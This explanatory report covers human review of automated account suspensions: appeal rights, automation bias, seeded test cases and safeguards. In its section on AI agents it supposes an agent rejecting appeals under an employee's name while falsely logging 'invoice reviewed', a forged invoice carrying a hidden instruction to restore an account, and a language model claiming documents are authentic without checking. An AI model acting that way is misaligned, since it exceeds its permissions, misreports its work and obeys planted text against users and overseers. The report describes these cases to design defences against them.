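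Article 22C is clearer on this point than most customer service rules. It entitles people to "human intervention", and according to the ICO's draft, a person must review the individual decision and have the authority to change it. Users must be able to start this review themselves.

Other laws give consumers a narrower right to human contact. Article 12 of the DSA requires a means of contact that is not purely automated, but it doesn't oblige the person who replies to reverse anything. A 2023 EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026, gives consumers a right to reach a person when a firm uses tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the contract and, "in justified cases", after it. That might help someone whose payment app has frozen her money, but not someone locked out of Instagram.

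### While the user waits

Under the ICO's draft, a company must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month, or three if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no specific deadline. A month would be too long for Marta, so a platform may need a shorter limit for users who have lost income. It should also publish the age of its oldest open appeals. If it reports only how long closed appeals took, cases still open after months don't appear in the figures.

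Users also need enough time to appeal. Meta gives them 180 days to appeal a suspension, according to AARP, and the DSA requires at least six months from the day the platform informs them of the decision. Article 20 gives users no right to a second internal appeal if the first is refused. Because Hanson was an EU user, though, Meta had to give her a reasoned decision and tell her about outside dispute bodies.

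A status page would spare people much of the uncertainty. The Board suggests a dashboard that shows past violations, the account's current status and the progress of any appeal, and that users can still open after a ban. Without one, people try other routes. Ross-Davie wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, sent a legal demand to California and asked her member of parliament for help. She got her account back but never learned which of these had worked. Penk's ministry, which had opened an inbox for small businesses with suspended accounts, forwarded 457 matters to Meta on behalf of about 192 people and businesses, an average of more than two each. Some may have lost several accounts, but people often send repeated messages because nobody has told them where their case stands.

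Meta told Hanson that it would permanently delete all her information. A platform has to preserve users' data until they can no longer appeal, and they should be able to download their own files in the meantime. The platform can isolate illegal material and preserve it only where the law allows. If users win an appeal and then complain that photographs are missing, the software probably deleted them too early.

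Payments can also continue after a suspension. Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in New Zealand, lost his account after he posted that he was looking for a paid babysitter. FutureFive reports that Meta charged him $1,319.39 for advertisements he could no longer pause. The software should stop such charges as soon as it locks the owner out.

Appeals must be free. Article 20 requires this for complaints in the EU, but platforms may still charge for support outside the formal complaint system. McDowall paid $72 for a subscription that promised access to a human agent, raised his case five times, and then found Meta had blocked him. Ault's subscription got her another chatbot, according to SmarterArticles. Ross-Davie also paid $200 to a scammer who promised to recover her account. To check whether paying improves a user's chances, a platform can compare how often paying and non-paying users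 get their accounts back. It should also compare cases brought by journalists or politicians with ordinary appeals on similar facts. If the journalists' and politicians' cases succeed far more often, the ordinary appeal process isn't working.

### Measuring how many people get through

Suppose 90% of wrongly suspended users on the illustrative platform see the notice. Of those, 70% can open the appeal form, 80% of that group file in time, and 80% of those who file get past the chatbot. The share who reach a person is:

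$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.40$$

Six in ten users never reach a person, even though none of these rates looks disastrous on its own. The table applies the rates to the 99,900 honest users the platform suspends each month. The last column shows the share who would reach a person if everyone got through that step and the other rates stayed the same.

| Illustrative step | Pass rate | Users remaining | Users lost | Share reaching a person if all passed |
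|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the notice | 90% | 89,910 | 9,990 | 45% |
| Open the form | 70% | 62,937 | 26,973 | 58% |
| File in time | 80% | 50,350 | 12,587 | 50% |
| Get past the chatbot | 80% | 40,280 | 10,070 | 50% |

The form is the best place to start. If everyone who saw the notice could open the form, about 17,260 more honest users a month would reach a person. At a restoration rate of 80%, reviewers would return roughly 13,800 of their accounts. If appeals from rule-breakers rose in the same proportion, from 9,500 to about 13,570, the platform would need 30 more reviewers, each handling 720 cases a month. They would cost €120,000 a month, or about €9 per additional account restored to an honest user.

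Late filing stops more people than the chatbot does, but only because more people are left at that step. Fixing either would raise the overall share who reach a person by the same amount. Fixing only one step would not get 90% of wrongly suspended users to a person. That would take a pass rate of about 97% at each of the four steps.

The rates will also vary between groups. If hackers have changed the contact details on accounts, perhaps half the owners see the notice, and 40% of those can open the form. With the other two rates unchanged, only 13% of all these owners reach a person.

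A platform can record how many users drop out at each step, but its logs won't show why. A spammer may give up because he knows he has no case, and an honest seller because the form rejects her phone number. The platform can ask a random sample of these users why they stopped, using contact details from before the suspension. It can also count error messages and failed uploads, which point to a fault in the form.

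Platforms should measure time to a human from the moment of the lockout until a person with the power to reverse the decision opens the case. An automatic reply does not count. They should also track the share of all locked-out users who reach a person within three days, rather than rely on the average wait among those who get through, because that average can fall when more users give up. Suppose that out of 100 wrongly suspended users, 30 reach a person after two days, ten after twelve days, and 60 never do. The average wait for the 40 who succeed is 4.5 days. If the chatbot becomes more frustrating and the ten slow cases give up, the average falls to two days although fewer people get help, while the share who reach a person within three days stays at 30%.

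The platform cannot calculate these figures for honest users alone, because it doesn't know which suspended users are honest. It can approximate them by paying testers to use accounts that it then suspends without warning the support staff. With 200 tests a month, the platform could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of testers who reach an employee. Some testers should also lose access to their email, and others should appeal with a screen reader or in a less common language. Testers who reach an employee should also find out whether that employee could have restored the account.

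## Giving the reviewer the power and means to reverse a decision

Reaching an employee helps Marta only if that employee can find the mistake and undo it. On the illustrative platform, about 40% of wrongly suspended users reach a reviewer, and the estimates so far are based on reviewers reinstating 80% of the honest users they see. The true reinstatement rate could be much lower if reviewers see little besides the score, have no time to check anything else, or expect trouble when they overrule the software.

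### What a reviewer needs

The appeals officer needs the facts behind the score, such as the sign-in records, the listings and Marta's past sales, as well as Marta's explanation and the invoice. If the file shows only "0.97, suspend", the officer has no basis for disagreeing.

Training should cover the ways the system fails. The EDPS recommends showing staff real cases in which the system was wrong and cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. At Marta's marketplace, one such case would be that of an honest seller who bought a closing shop's stock.

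Reviewers need enough time to act on what they have learned. The EDPS describes outsourced content moderators who must judge a flagged post within seconds. This platform's cost estimates allow ten minutes per appeal, which is enough to read an invoice but perhaps not to contact the shop that issued it. If a proper review takes twenty minutes, the 49,460 monthly appeals require about 137 reviewers instead of 69.

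Formal authority to reverse a decision can have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. A marketplace can also discourage reversals by letting reviewers uphold a suspension with one click but requiring a manager's signature to reverse it. Even if the manager always signs, a reviewer with a long queue has an incentive to uphold suspensions because it is quicker.

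Reviewers must also be safe from punishment for disagreeing with the system. The UK regulator, the ICO, has said that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Managers may penalise reviewers unintentionally through the way they measure performance. Suppose the platform records an error against a reviewer whenever a user she restored later commits fraud, but records nothing when she refuses to restore an honest user. If she thinks a seller is 60% likely to be honest, restoring him carries up to a 40% risk of a recorded error, while refusing carries none.

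Performance targets can also undermine human review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

### The British and Californian standards

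The ICO's draft guidance has five criteria for human involvement before a decision. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

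The ICO uses almost the same list for the review that a user requests after an automated decision, but leaves out understanding the system's logic. It adds that the company should give the reviewer all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and require her to consider any evidence from the user. In both situations, the company should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The criteria could still change, because the ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

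California's equivalent is section 7221(b)(1) of its privacy regulations. In the copy on the compliance website myctrl.tools, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it and any other relevant information, consider what the user submits, and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer "may" also consider other sources. The British draft is stricter about evidence, since the company would have to hand over everything the system used. California's wording has more legal force because it is part of a regulation, which took effect on 1 January 2026 under the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Neither set of criteria includes a minimum time per case or the ICO's earlier point about penalties.

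The Californian duty covers a narrower set of cases than the British one. The decision must be on the state's closed list, and software must have made it without human involvement. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, human involvement requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

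According to the National Law Review, a business must generally let people opt out of automated significant decisions unless it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A platform that offers the opt-out apparently doesn't have to offer the appeal as well, so if software alone deactivates a driver who never opted out, she could have no right under this rule to reach a person. An automation boundary requires the appeal even if the platform offers an opt-out.

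### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer can meet all these criteria and still accept a wrong score. According to a 2017 paper by Cummings, which the EDPS summarises, people in aviation tend to ignore contrary information or stop looking for it once they accept a computer's answer as correct. Time pressure can make this worse. The experiment with radiologists showed that expertise alone does not reliably prevent it.

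Explanations don't reliably prevent overreliance either. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. Some saw a machine-learning recommendation, with various kinds of explanation. Accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easy-to-understand explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) did find explanations useful, especially when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to be right. Yet Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations could increase overreliance. A platform therefore can't assume that adding "new device, new location, forty listings" to the file will make a reviewer more critical. Those details are accurate in Marta's case and might persuade the reviewer that the suspension is justified.

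The largest of these experiments concerns discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran field experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, and added interviews and workshops. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and showed recommendations to some participants but not others. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether the company stated those interests or only implied them.

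That result gives reason to doubt that reviewers will filter out a model's biases. A reviewer sees one case at a time, and a refusal that looks reasonable on its own may belong to a pattern that only shows up across thousands of cases. The result also suggests that what managers say affects reviewers' decisions. If managers talk only about fraud losses, reviewers may uphold doubtful suspensions without being told to.

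None of these experiments involved account suspensions. Appeals officers have one advantage over the radiologists because the user tells them where the mistake might be. But they also handle many similar cases in a row, which could make them less attentive. Each platform has to measure the size of the effect for itself.

One inexpensive precaution is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's output, which the EDPS suggests when the task isn't urgent. The appeals officer would read the invoice and the sign-in records, write down a provisional decision, and then see the 0.97 score. She could still change her decision, but the platform would have a record of how often she did so after seeing the score.

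### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The table pairs each with an illustrative failure in an account appeal.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in an appeal |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | A seller buys forty cameras at once from a closing shop |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It scores her at 0.97 and suspends her |
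| Its output doesn't influence human judgement | The reviewer sees the score first and suspects that the invoice is forged |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The reviewer confirms every score above 0.95 |
| The person has authority to decide | A manager must approve every reversal |
| People and machines work better in combination | Review is slow, and the reviewer still repeats the model's errors |
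| The person has the tools to override the system | She can reopen the account but can't release the money |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A tidy list of signals makes a wrong suspension look sound |
| Oversight makes up for the system's shortcomings | Managers postpone repairs to the model because reviewers catch some errors |
| The person knows what to do | Nobody has told her whether a supplier's email counts as proof |
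| The person is able to do it | By her fortieth case of the day, she is skimming |
| The person has the right intentions | Her bonus depends on how many cases she closes |

Most of these failures are beyond the reviewer's control. The EDPS warns against blaming the employee who missed an error before asking why the procedure made it easy to miss. A platform that disciplines the reviewer after a wrongful refusal may leave the next reviewer with the same missing button or bad bonus scheme.

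The assumption that human oversight makes up for a poor system also gives companies an excuse to release one. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. Its providers expected oncologists to catch these errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. Appeals reviewers are in an even weaker position because most wrongly suspended users never reach them.

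### What reviewers did in overturned seller appeals

Evidence from a real appeals desk suggests that reviewers' access to information may matter as much as their attitude. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studies appeals on a large e-commerce platform, where a second reviewer re-examines sellers' appeals that a first reviewer has rejected and may overturn the rejection. Two of the three researchers work at Amazon. The paper reports that second reviewers often reach a different answer because they make additional checks, such as consulting a supplier database or confirming that an invoice is genuine. The first reviewers often reasoned well enough but had less information.

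In one case, a customer complained about food three months past its date. The seller had sent it through Amazon's warehouses, so it was unclear who was at fault. Over three stages and 107 days, reviewers examined the seller's stock records, confirmed the storage conditions and contacted the supplier. They found one defect among 4,523 transactions and decided in the seller's favour. The checks were thorough, but a small seller might not survive such a long wait.

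Reviewers overturned the first decision in 19 of 27 test cases. Those cases involved an average of 4.89 investigative actions (standard deviation 2.8), compared with 2.00 in the other eight (standard deviation 1.2). If the cases were a random sample, the true difference would probably be between about 1.3 and 4.5 actions, so chance would be an unlikely explanation despite the small sample.

The cases are not enough to show that additional checks cause reversals. A reviewer who already suspects a mistake may gather more proof before overruling a colleague, and may record more of her work. The cases also don't show how often first reviewers are wrong. Second reviewers overturned 70% of the test cases but reinstated only 35% of sellers (48 of 136) when the researchers later ran their software on live appeals.

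The figures also have problems. Du and colleagues describe the averages as investigative actions in the text but label them "System" in a table, so they may count steps the software identified rather than steps people took. They also report an average of 3.33 findings for cases that reviewers did not overturn. Eight whole numbers cannot average 3.33, so either that group had fewer than eight cases or the figure is wrong. The study supports giving reviewers the time and tools to make additional checks, but a platform can't use it to determine how many checks are enough.

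### Where AI help begins to decide the case

Du and colleagues built their software to predict the second reviewer's decision. It extracts the checks that reviewers made in past cases and searches the new case for evidence of similar checks. If an essential check is missing, it requests the specific information needed, such as the supplier's original invoice.

This help is useful because Marta would receive a specific request on Tuesday morning instead of a refusal, and the appeals officer would see which checks nobody had made. An ordinary language model is riskier. The researchers warn that it may write that a supplier's documents appear authentic when it has no way to verify them, and a busy reviewer who reads this might skip the check.

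In offline tests, a language model alone agreed with the human experts 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model had to base its answer on specific checks and could request more information, and to 95.8% with the full system. These percentages match 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, so the last improvement apparently came from two cases.

In live use, the software agreed with the human reviewer in 132 of 136 cases (97.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 96.3%). Du and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the software recommended reinstating 47 sellers, all of whom reviewers reinstated, and rejecting 85, of whom reviewers reinstated one. Du and colleagues attribute the disagreements to checks that the software couldn't make, such as inspecting a warehouse bin. That is a good reason for software to ask for more information, but it apparently recommended rejecting the one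 seller whom reviewers then reinstated.

Automatic reinstatement would have removed about a third of the cases from the reviewers' queue. Although there were no errors among 47 cases, the true rate of mistaken reinstatements could be as high as about 6%, a risk that many platforms might accept. Automatic refusal would have left one seller suspended whom a person judged entitled to return. An automation boundary would let software reinstate sellers on its own but not issue a final refusal.

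Agreement with reviewers is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. If the second reviewer was wrong, software that reached the same decision is still counted as correct. Some of the agreement could also be automation bias if reviewers saw the software's answer before deciding. Software is safest when it organises the evidence without recommending an outcome, but if it chooses which three of a user's ten files to display, that choice may still determine the reviewer's decision.

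### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

Companies' own descriptions of human checking aren't very informative. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These answers don't show how many mistakes the checkers caught.

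Airport security software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this method for keeping people attentive when real errors are rare. A platform can do the same at its appeals desk by adding test cases, starting with suspensions it knows to be wrong.

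Suppose the illustrative platform places 200 such cases in the queue over a month, and reviewers reverse 120 of them. They have corrected 60% of the known errors. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%, well below the assumed 80%.

The platform should also include 200 suspensions that it knows to be correct, because a reviewer who restores every account would get a perfect score on the wrongful ones. If reviewers restore 10 of these correctly suspended accounts, the rate of mistaken restorations is 5%, give or take three points. At ten minutes each, the 400 seeded cases take about 67 hours, just over half of one reviewer's month.

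The platform can now estimate how many wrongful suspensions it puts right. Since 40% of wrongly suspended users reach a person and reviewers correct 60% of those cases:

$$0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.24$$

Only 24% of wrongful suspensions are corrected. Of the 99,900 honest users whom the software suspends each month, about 24,000 get their accounts back and 76,000 do not. Access and review count equally in this calculation. Raising the share of these users who reach a person from 40% to 50% would raise the share of suspensions corrected to 30%, and so would raising the correction rate among those who reach a person from 60% to 75%.

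The result depends on which cases staff seed. If they all come from successful appeals, they will contain mistakes that reviewers have already shown they can spot, and the score will be too high. Better sources include suspensions later proved wrong by evidence such as a bank's confirmation that the real owner had signed in, and accounts run by paid testers. The cases should include the evidence that users really send, including blurred photographs and badly translated letters. Staff must also ensure that reversing a seeded case doesn't restore a real account, and should wait until a batch is complete before giving feedback, so that reviewers can't warn each other.

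A variation of the test measures automation bias directly. The platform shows the software's score in a random half of the seeded wrongful suspensions and hides it in the rest. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of 200 suspensions with the score and 75% of 200 without it. That difference of 15 points, give or take nine, would be good evidence that the score is misleading them. If hiding the score makes no difference, reviewers are more likely to be missing errors because of missing evidence, too little time or unclear rules.

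Two hundred seeded errors spread across 69 reviewers is about three each, far too few to judge an individual. Measuring one reviewer's correction rate to within ten percentage points would take about 90 seeded errors, an eighth of that reviewer's monthly cases. Ranking reviewers on three cases would mostly reward luck and might make them more cautious about reversing anything.

If the score is poor, a second opinion may help. The EDPS describes the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision, either after the first person or independently at the same time. Suppose a second reviewer on the illustrative platform examines every refusal without knowing that a colleague has already refused it. If each reviewer corrects 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they correct 84%, and the share of wrongful suspensions reversed rises from 24% to about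 34%. The platform would need 35 more reviewers and would restore roughly 9,600 more honest users a month, along with about 450 more rule-breakers.

The mistakes are probably related because both reviewers work from the same file, so the real gain would be smaller. Requiring two people to agree before restoring an account would have the opposite effect. On the same assumptions, they would correct only 36% of the errors that reached them.

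### Why a low reversal rate proves so little

Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 80 suspensions, all of them wrongful. Both have a reversal rate of 8%. The first platform has a good model, and only 100 of its appeals come from wrongly suspended users, so its reviewers miss 20. The second has a poor model, and 800 of its appeals come from wrongly suspended users, so its reviewers miss 720.

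Both companies could publish the 8% as evidence of an accurate model, and critics could cite it as evidence of rubber-stamping. Seeded cases would distinguish the two platforms, because reviewers would correct about 80% of known errors at the first and about 10% at the second.

Rates of agreement are equally hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could be catching every mistake if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but they are missing most of them if it is wrong 30% of the time. According to Data Protection Report's summary of the ICO's 2019 advice, the ICO wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because flagging agreement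 alone would pressure reviewers to reverse correct suspensions.

High reversal rates are also ambiguous. In its draft, the ICO tells companies that frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the automated system. Overly generous reviewers or selective appeals can also cause them.

With seeded results, a platform can work backwards from its reversal rate to the share of appeals that deserved to succeed. Let *r* be the reversal rate, *s* the share of known errors that reviewers correct and *t* the share of known rule-breakers they mistakenly restore. Then:

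$$\text{share of appeals that deserve to succeed} = \frac{r-t}{s-t}$$

On the illustrative platform, reviewers reverse about 49% of the suspensions they see. The formula therefore gives roughly (0.49 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05), or about 81% before rounding. With the seven-point margin in *s*, the estimate could range from about 72% to 93%. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, *s* is too high and the estimate is too low, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

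## Keeping the limit in force when models or rules change

A test with seeded cases shows how well reviewers worked in the month they took it. Engineers later retrain the model, lawyers rewrite the platform's rules and managers cut budgets. Any of these changes can let software make final decisions again, even though nobody repealed the limit.

### A small change in the model

Suppose the illustrative platform releases a new version of its fraud model. It catches as many rule-breakers as the old one but wrongly flags 0.15% of honest accounts instead of 0.1%. The share of all accounts that it classifies correctly slips from about 99.90% to 99.85%, which few managers would notice. Wrongful suspensions rise by half, from 99,900 a month to 149,850. If 40% of wrongly suspended users and 10% of rule-breakers still appeal, the monthly number of appeals becomes:

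$$0.40 \times 149{,}850 + 0.10 \times 95{,}000 = 69{,}440$$

Before the release, the platform received 49,460 appeals a month. It now needs about 96 reviewers instead of 69, which costs an extra €108,000 a month. If it hires nobody, the backlog grows by 19,980 appeals a month and reaches 59,940 after three months. A courier who appeals then can still reach a human reviewer, but she waits more than five weeks for one to open her case, and her rent is due before she gets an answer.

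Managers could stop the backlog from growing by cutting the time per case from ten minutes to about seven, or by letting software reject appeals that look hopeless. Reviewers would miss more mistakes with less time, and automatic rejections would break the limit on fully automated decisions.

A platform can also weaken the limit without touching the model:

| Change | How the limit fails | What would reveal it |
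|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Staff lower the cut-off for suspension from 0.95 to 0.90, and appeals outrun the reviewers | Suspensions jump on the day of the change |
| New platform rule | Software penalises something that users were free to do, with a penalty nobody has classified | A new reason appears in the suspension notices |
| Renamed penalty | "Suspension" becomes "extended verification", which the list of covered decisions doesn't name | Users lose the same access under another label |
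| Vendor swap | The new vendor's 0.95 means something different, and nobody there can correct a score | The two vendors disagree about the same accounts |
| AI agent with account permissions | An agent that answers support messages can also refuse appeals | One "employee" closes hundreds of cases an hour |
| Cut in review staff | Appeals wait until users give up | The oldest open appeal gets older every week |

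The effect of switching vendors is easy to underestimate because the threshold in the code stays the same. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some language models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive. Others, such as GPT-3.5, which its developer had trained on human feedback to be cautious, labelled too much. These tendencies held across several datasets. The models are old, so the research doesn't show which way a current one errs, but a platform that replaces one model with another can expect the mistakes to fall on different people.

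A new rule can have a large effect even if the model works perfectly. *Pinterest bans all nudity in the US* (Schneider, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Pinterest deleted its exceptions for nudity in art, science and history, and for content about breastfeeding and mastectomies. At first the change appeared only in the American English version of the guidelines, so a photograph of a sculpture could break the rules in one country and comply with them in another. If software applies such a rule to old posts, users can lose accounts over pictures that the platform allowed when they posted them.

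Companies may also misdescribe their own systems. The ICO studied recruitment software with help from more than 30 British employers. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that many employers called their tools decision support, although the regulator's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. A platform that classified its review process as human two years ago could be making the same mistake.

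### What companies have admitted after mass errors

In spring 2025, Pinterest users complained that they had lost their accounts without breaking any rule. On 1 May the company replied that it monitors for content that violates its guidelines and may deactivate accounts as a result, according to IBTimes UK's *Pinterest Mass Ban* (2025). Later that month it conceded that "an internal error led to over-enforcement and some accounts were mistakenly deactivated", in an apology quoted in TechIssuesToday's *Pinterest admits mistake for mass account bans*. In the apology, Pinterest didn't explain the error or give the number of accounts. Users also received notices that Pinterest's team was handling more requests than usual. A fault of this kind suspends users and also fills the queue for correcting the mistake.

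Meta gave an equally brief explanation when Facebook suspended many groups in June 2025, some of them with millions of members. It told Social Media Today that it was aware of "a technical error that impacted some Facebook Groups" and had resolved it. Many group administrators learned they could expect their groups back within 48 hours. DTiNews' *Meta confirms mass suspension of Facebook groups due to technical error* adds that Meta did not disclose the cause. Press reports suggested a link to AI moderation, but nobody has confirmed one.

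In March 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged accounts for roughly 12 hours and that X had reinstated 99% of them, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Without a total, we can't tell how many accounts the remaining 1% represents. Users had been complaining for several days, longer than the bug reportedly lasted, so the filter may not explain every suspension. Some said that X rejected their appeals instantly, and that it sent emails saying an account was restored when it still didn't work.

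The same month, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, admitted that an automated system had wrongly flagged several users, including members of the trans community. It restored their accounts and switched the system off while it worked on improvements, according to a Verge article reproduced by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026). Automattic had been adapting its systems to keep up with bad actors, as every platform has to.

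A change that a company makes to obey the law can also go wrong. Slack's *An apology and an update* describes how the workplace messaging service updated the location data it used to comply with American sanctions, and mistakenly deactivated accounts. Slack then decided to block access from internet addresses in embargoed countries instead of deactivating accounts, so travellers could use their accounts again once they left.

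Discord already required a person to review flagged images before it acted. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material and sometimes wrongly flags a harmless picture. The software is supposed to pause the user's uploads while an employee checks. Instead, a bug banned the account and kept the ban in place after staff had cleared the user. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) reports that the bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards, and another 200 in a single weekend over pictures of grids such as chessboards.

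Discord acknowledged the problem on 7 July, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). It had more than 200 million monthly users and had wrongly banned about one in 24,000 of them, too few to stand out in overall statistics. The company said it had unbanned everyone affected, but other users disputed this in a note attached to its post, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

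A payment can get stuck in the same way. A customer of the finance app Revolut told The Irish Times (*Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account*, 2026) that he had gone 20 days without access to his salary. By his account, Revolut told him that an automated approval "did not sync to release the funds", but at other times called the delay a security check. These explanations conflict. If the first is right, the system had approved the payment and was still withholding it.

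### Checking for a human decision before a penalty takes effect

Discord's staff made the right decisions, but the software could ban users without them. A platform can prevent this by giving a single program, an *enforcement gate*, the sole power to change an account's status. The fraud model, the support tools and any other software can only send it requests, which it handles in this order:

1. It identifies the penalty by its effect on the user, such as blocking sales or withholding money, and looks up that effect in the list of covered decisions.
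2. If the list requires prior review, it looks for a human decision record. The record names the reviewer, the account, the exact penalty, the evidence she opened and her reasons.
3. It checks that the record is recent, matches the request and has not already served for another penalty.
4. If the record is missing or invalid, it refuses the penalty. Where the list permits a short hold, it can apply one with an end time.
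5. It logs the request and the result, along with the versions of the model, the platform's rules and the list.

If a human reviews suspensions only on appeal, the gate can't require a record of human review before the suspension itself, but it should require one before any step that makes the suspension final, such as rejecting an appeal, deleting the user's files or confiscating her money. It should also block any suspension until the notice and a working appeal link are ready.

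The gate is useless if software can create the records. An *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps in other software, worsens this risk. Suppose Marta's marketplace gives an agent an employee's login to answer support messages. The agent could open her appeal, write "invoice reviewed" and reject the appeal, and the log would show the employee's name.

An agent therefore needs its own identity. It can collect evidence, ask Marta for the invoice and propose a decision, but only a reviewer can sign the record, for example by touching a physical security key. A reviewer who signs forty proposals in a minute is still rubber-stamping them, and seeded cases can expose this. Agents can also wrongly restore accounts. A fraudster might hide an instruction to restore his account in a forged invoice, so the platform should cap how many accounts an agent can reopen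 in an hour.

A second check should look for penalties that remain after a reviewer has cleared the user. Each night, the platform can compare the list of cleared users with the list of accounts still restricted. Any account on both lists indicates a fault. At Discord, this comparison could have revealed the bug in May, after the first few bans.

If every penalty depends on one program, thieves could benefit whenever it fails. A simple backup that can only impose short holds reduces that danger. Old administration tools are a bigger problem, because an employee in a hurry can use one to change an account directly. The platform can find these cases by looking for status changes missing from the gate's log.

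### Who can change the list

The gate enforces whatever the list contains, so anyone who can edit the list can switch off the limit. The platform should store every version of the list with its date, the reason for the change and the names of the people who approved it. The head of appeals and a lawyer would be suitable approvers, but not the manager who pays for the reviewers, because removing a decision from the list would save that manager money.

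One approver should be able to add a penalty to the list of covered penalties on the day someone discovers it, but removing one should take two approvers and a waiting period of perhaps 30 days, during which staff estimate how many users would lose the chance to reach a person. The gate should treat any penalty not yet classified as covered. If a team invents "extended verification", for example, the software would not impose it until someone has classified it.

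This default will sometimes delay harmless features, and product teams will complain. But if unknown penalties were exempt, any penalty with a new name would not be covered by the limit until someone noticed it.

New entries must keep describing effects on users, as Slack's change of approach shows. Deactivating an account and blocking it in certain countries can serve the same legal purpose, but a blocked traveller regains access by going home, while a deactivated user has to persuade someone to restore the account.

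### Testing a new version before it can suspend anyone

Before releasing a model, engineers can test it on old cases with known answers. The most useful are past reversals. Reviewers on the illustrative platform restore about 24,000 honest users a month, and a new version should flag fewer of those accounts than the old one did. The test also needs confirmed rule-breakers, because without them a model that never flagged anyone would get a perfect score. Staff should withhold some cases from the engineers, who might otherwise train the model on them.

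Past reversals include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so the next step is to run the new version alongside the old one on live accounts, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. In the worked example, the new model would flag about 8,160 accounts a day compared with the old model's 6,500, so the difference would be obvious within a day.

If the new version flags more accounts, fraud could have increased. To check, reviewers can examine a random sample of the accounts that only the new version flags. They will miss some mistakes, since nobody has asked those users for an invoice. The platform should also compare which accounts each version flags, because two versions could flag the same number of accounts and still wrong different people.

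A trial without penalties tests detection but not enforcement. It would have missed the fault at Discord, where staff were already catching the false matches and the fault was in what the software did to the account. The platform therefore has to release the new version in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of accounts chosen at random, and decide in advance what will stop the release.

Among 1% of the platform's accounts, the old model would produce about 455 suspensions in a week and the faulty one about 571. A rule that halts the release at 523 suspensions, 15% above the old model's number, would catch this fault about 98% of the time and would rarely stop a sound release by chance. During that week, the faulty model would suspend about 117 more honest users than the old one. If the platform had released it to everyone at once, it would have suspended 11,655 more.

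The release should also halt, without any statistical test, if the gate finds a single covered penalty without a valid record, if an account is still locked an hour after a reviewer clears it, or if an urgent appeal waits longer than three days. X's spam filter ran for roughly 12 hours. If X had limited it to 1% of accounts on its first day, it would have flagged about 99% fewer people by mistake, assuming the errors were spread evenly.

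The staged release is unlikely to reveal errors that affect only a small group of users. If 200 sellers a month buy up closing-down stock, only about two will be in the first 1%. The set of old reversals therefore has to include cases like Marta's.

This testing delays good changes as well as bad ones. In November 2025, Google said that over several months it had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80% and was resolving 99% of their appeals within 24 hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Advertiser Suspension Improvements* (2025). Google credited clearer policies and better appeals as well as AI. On the illustrative platform, an 80% cut would spare nearly 80,000 honest users a month, so delaying it by a month for testing would harm that many.

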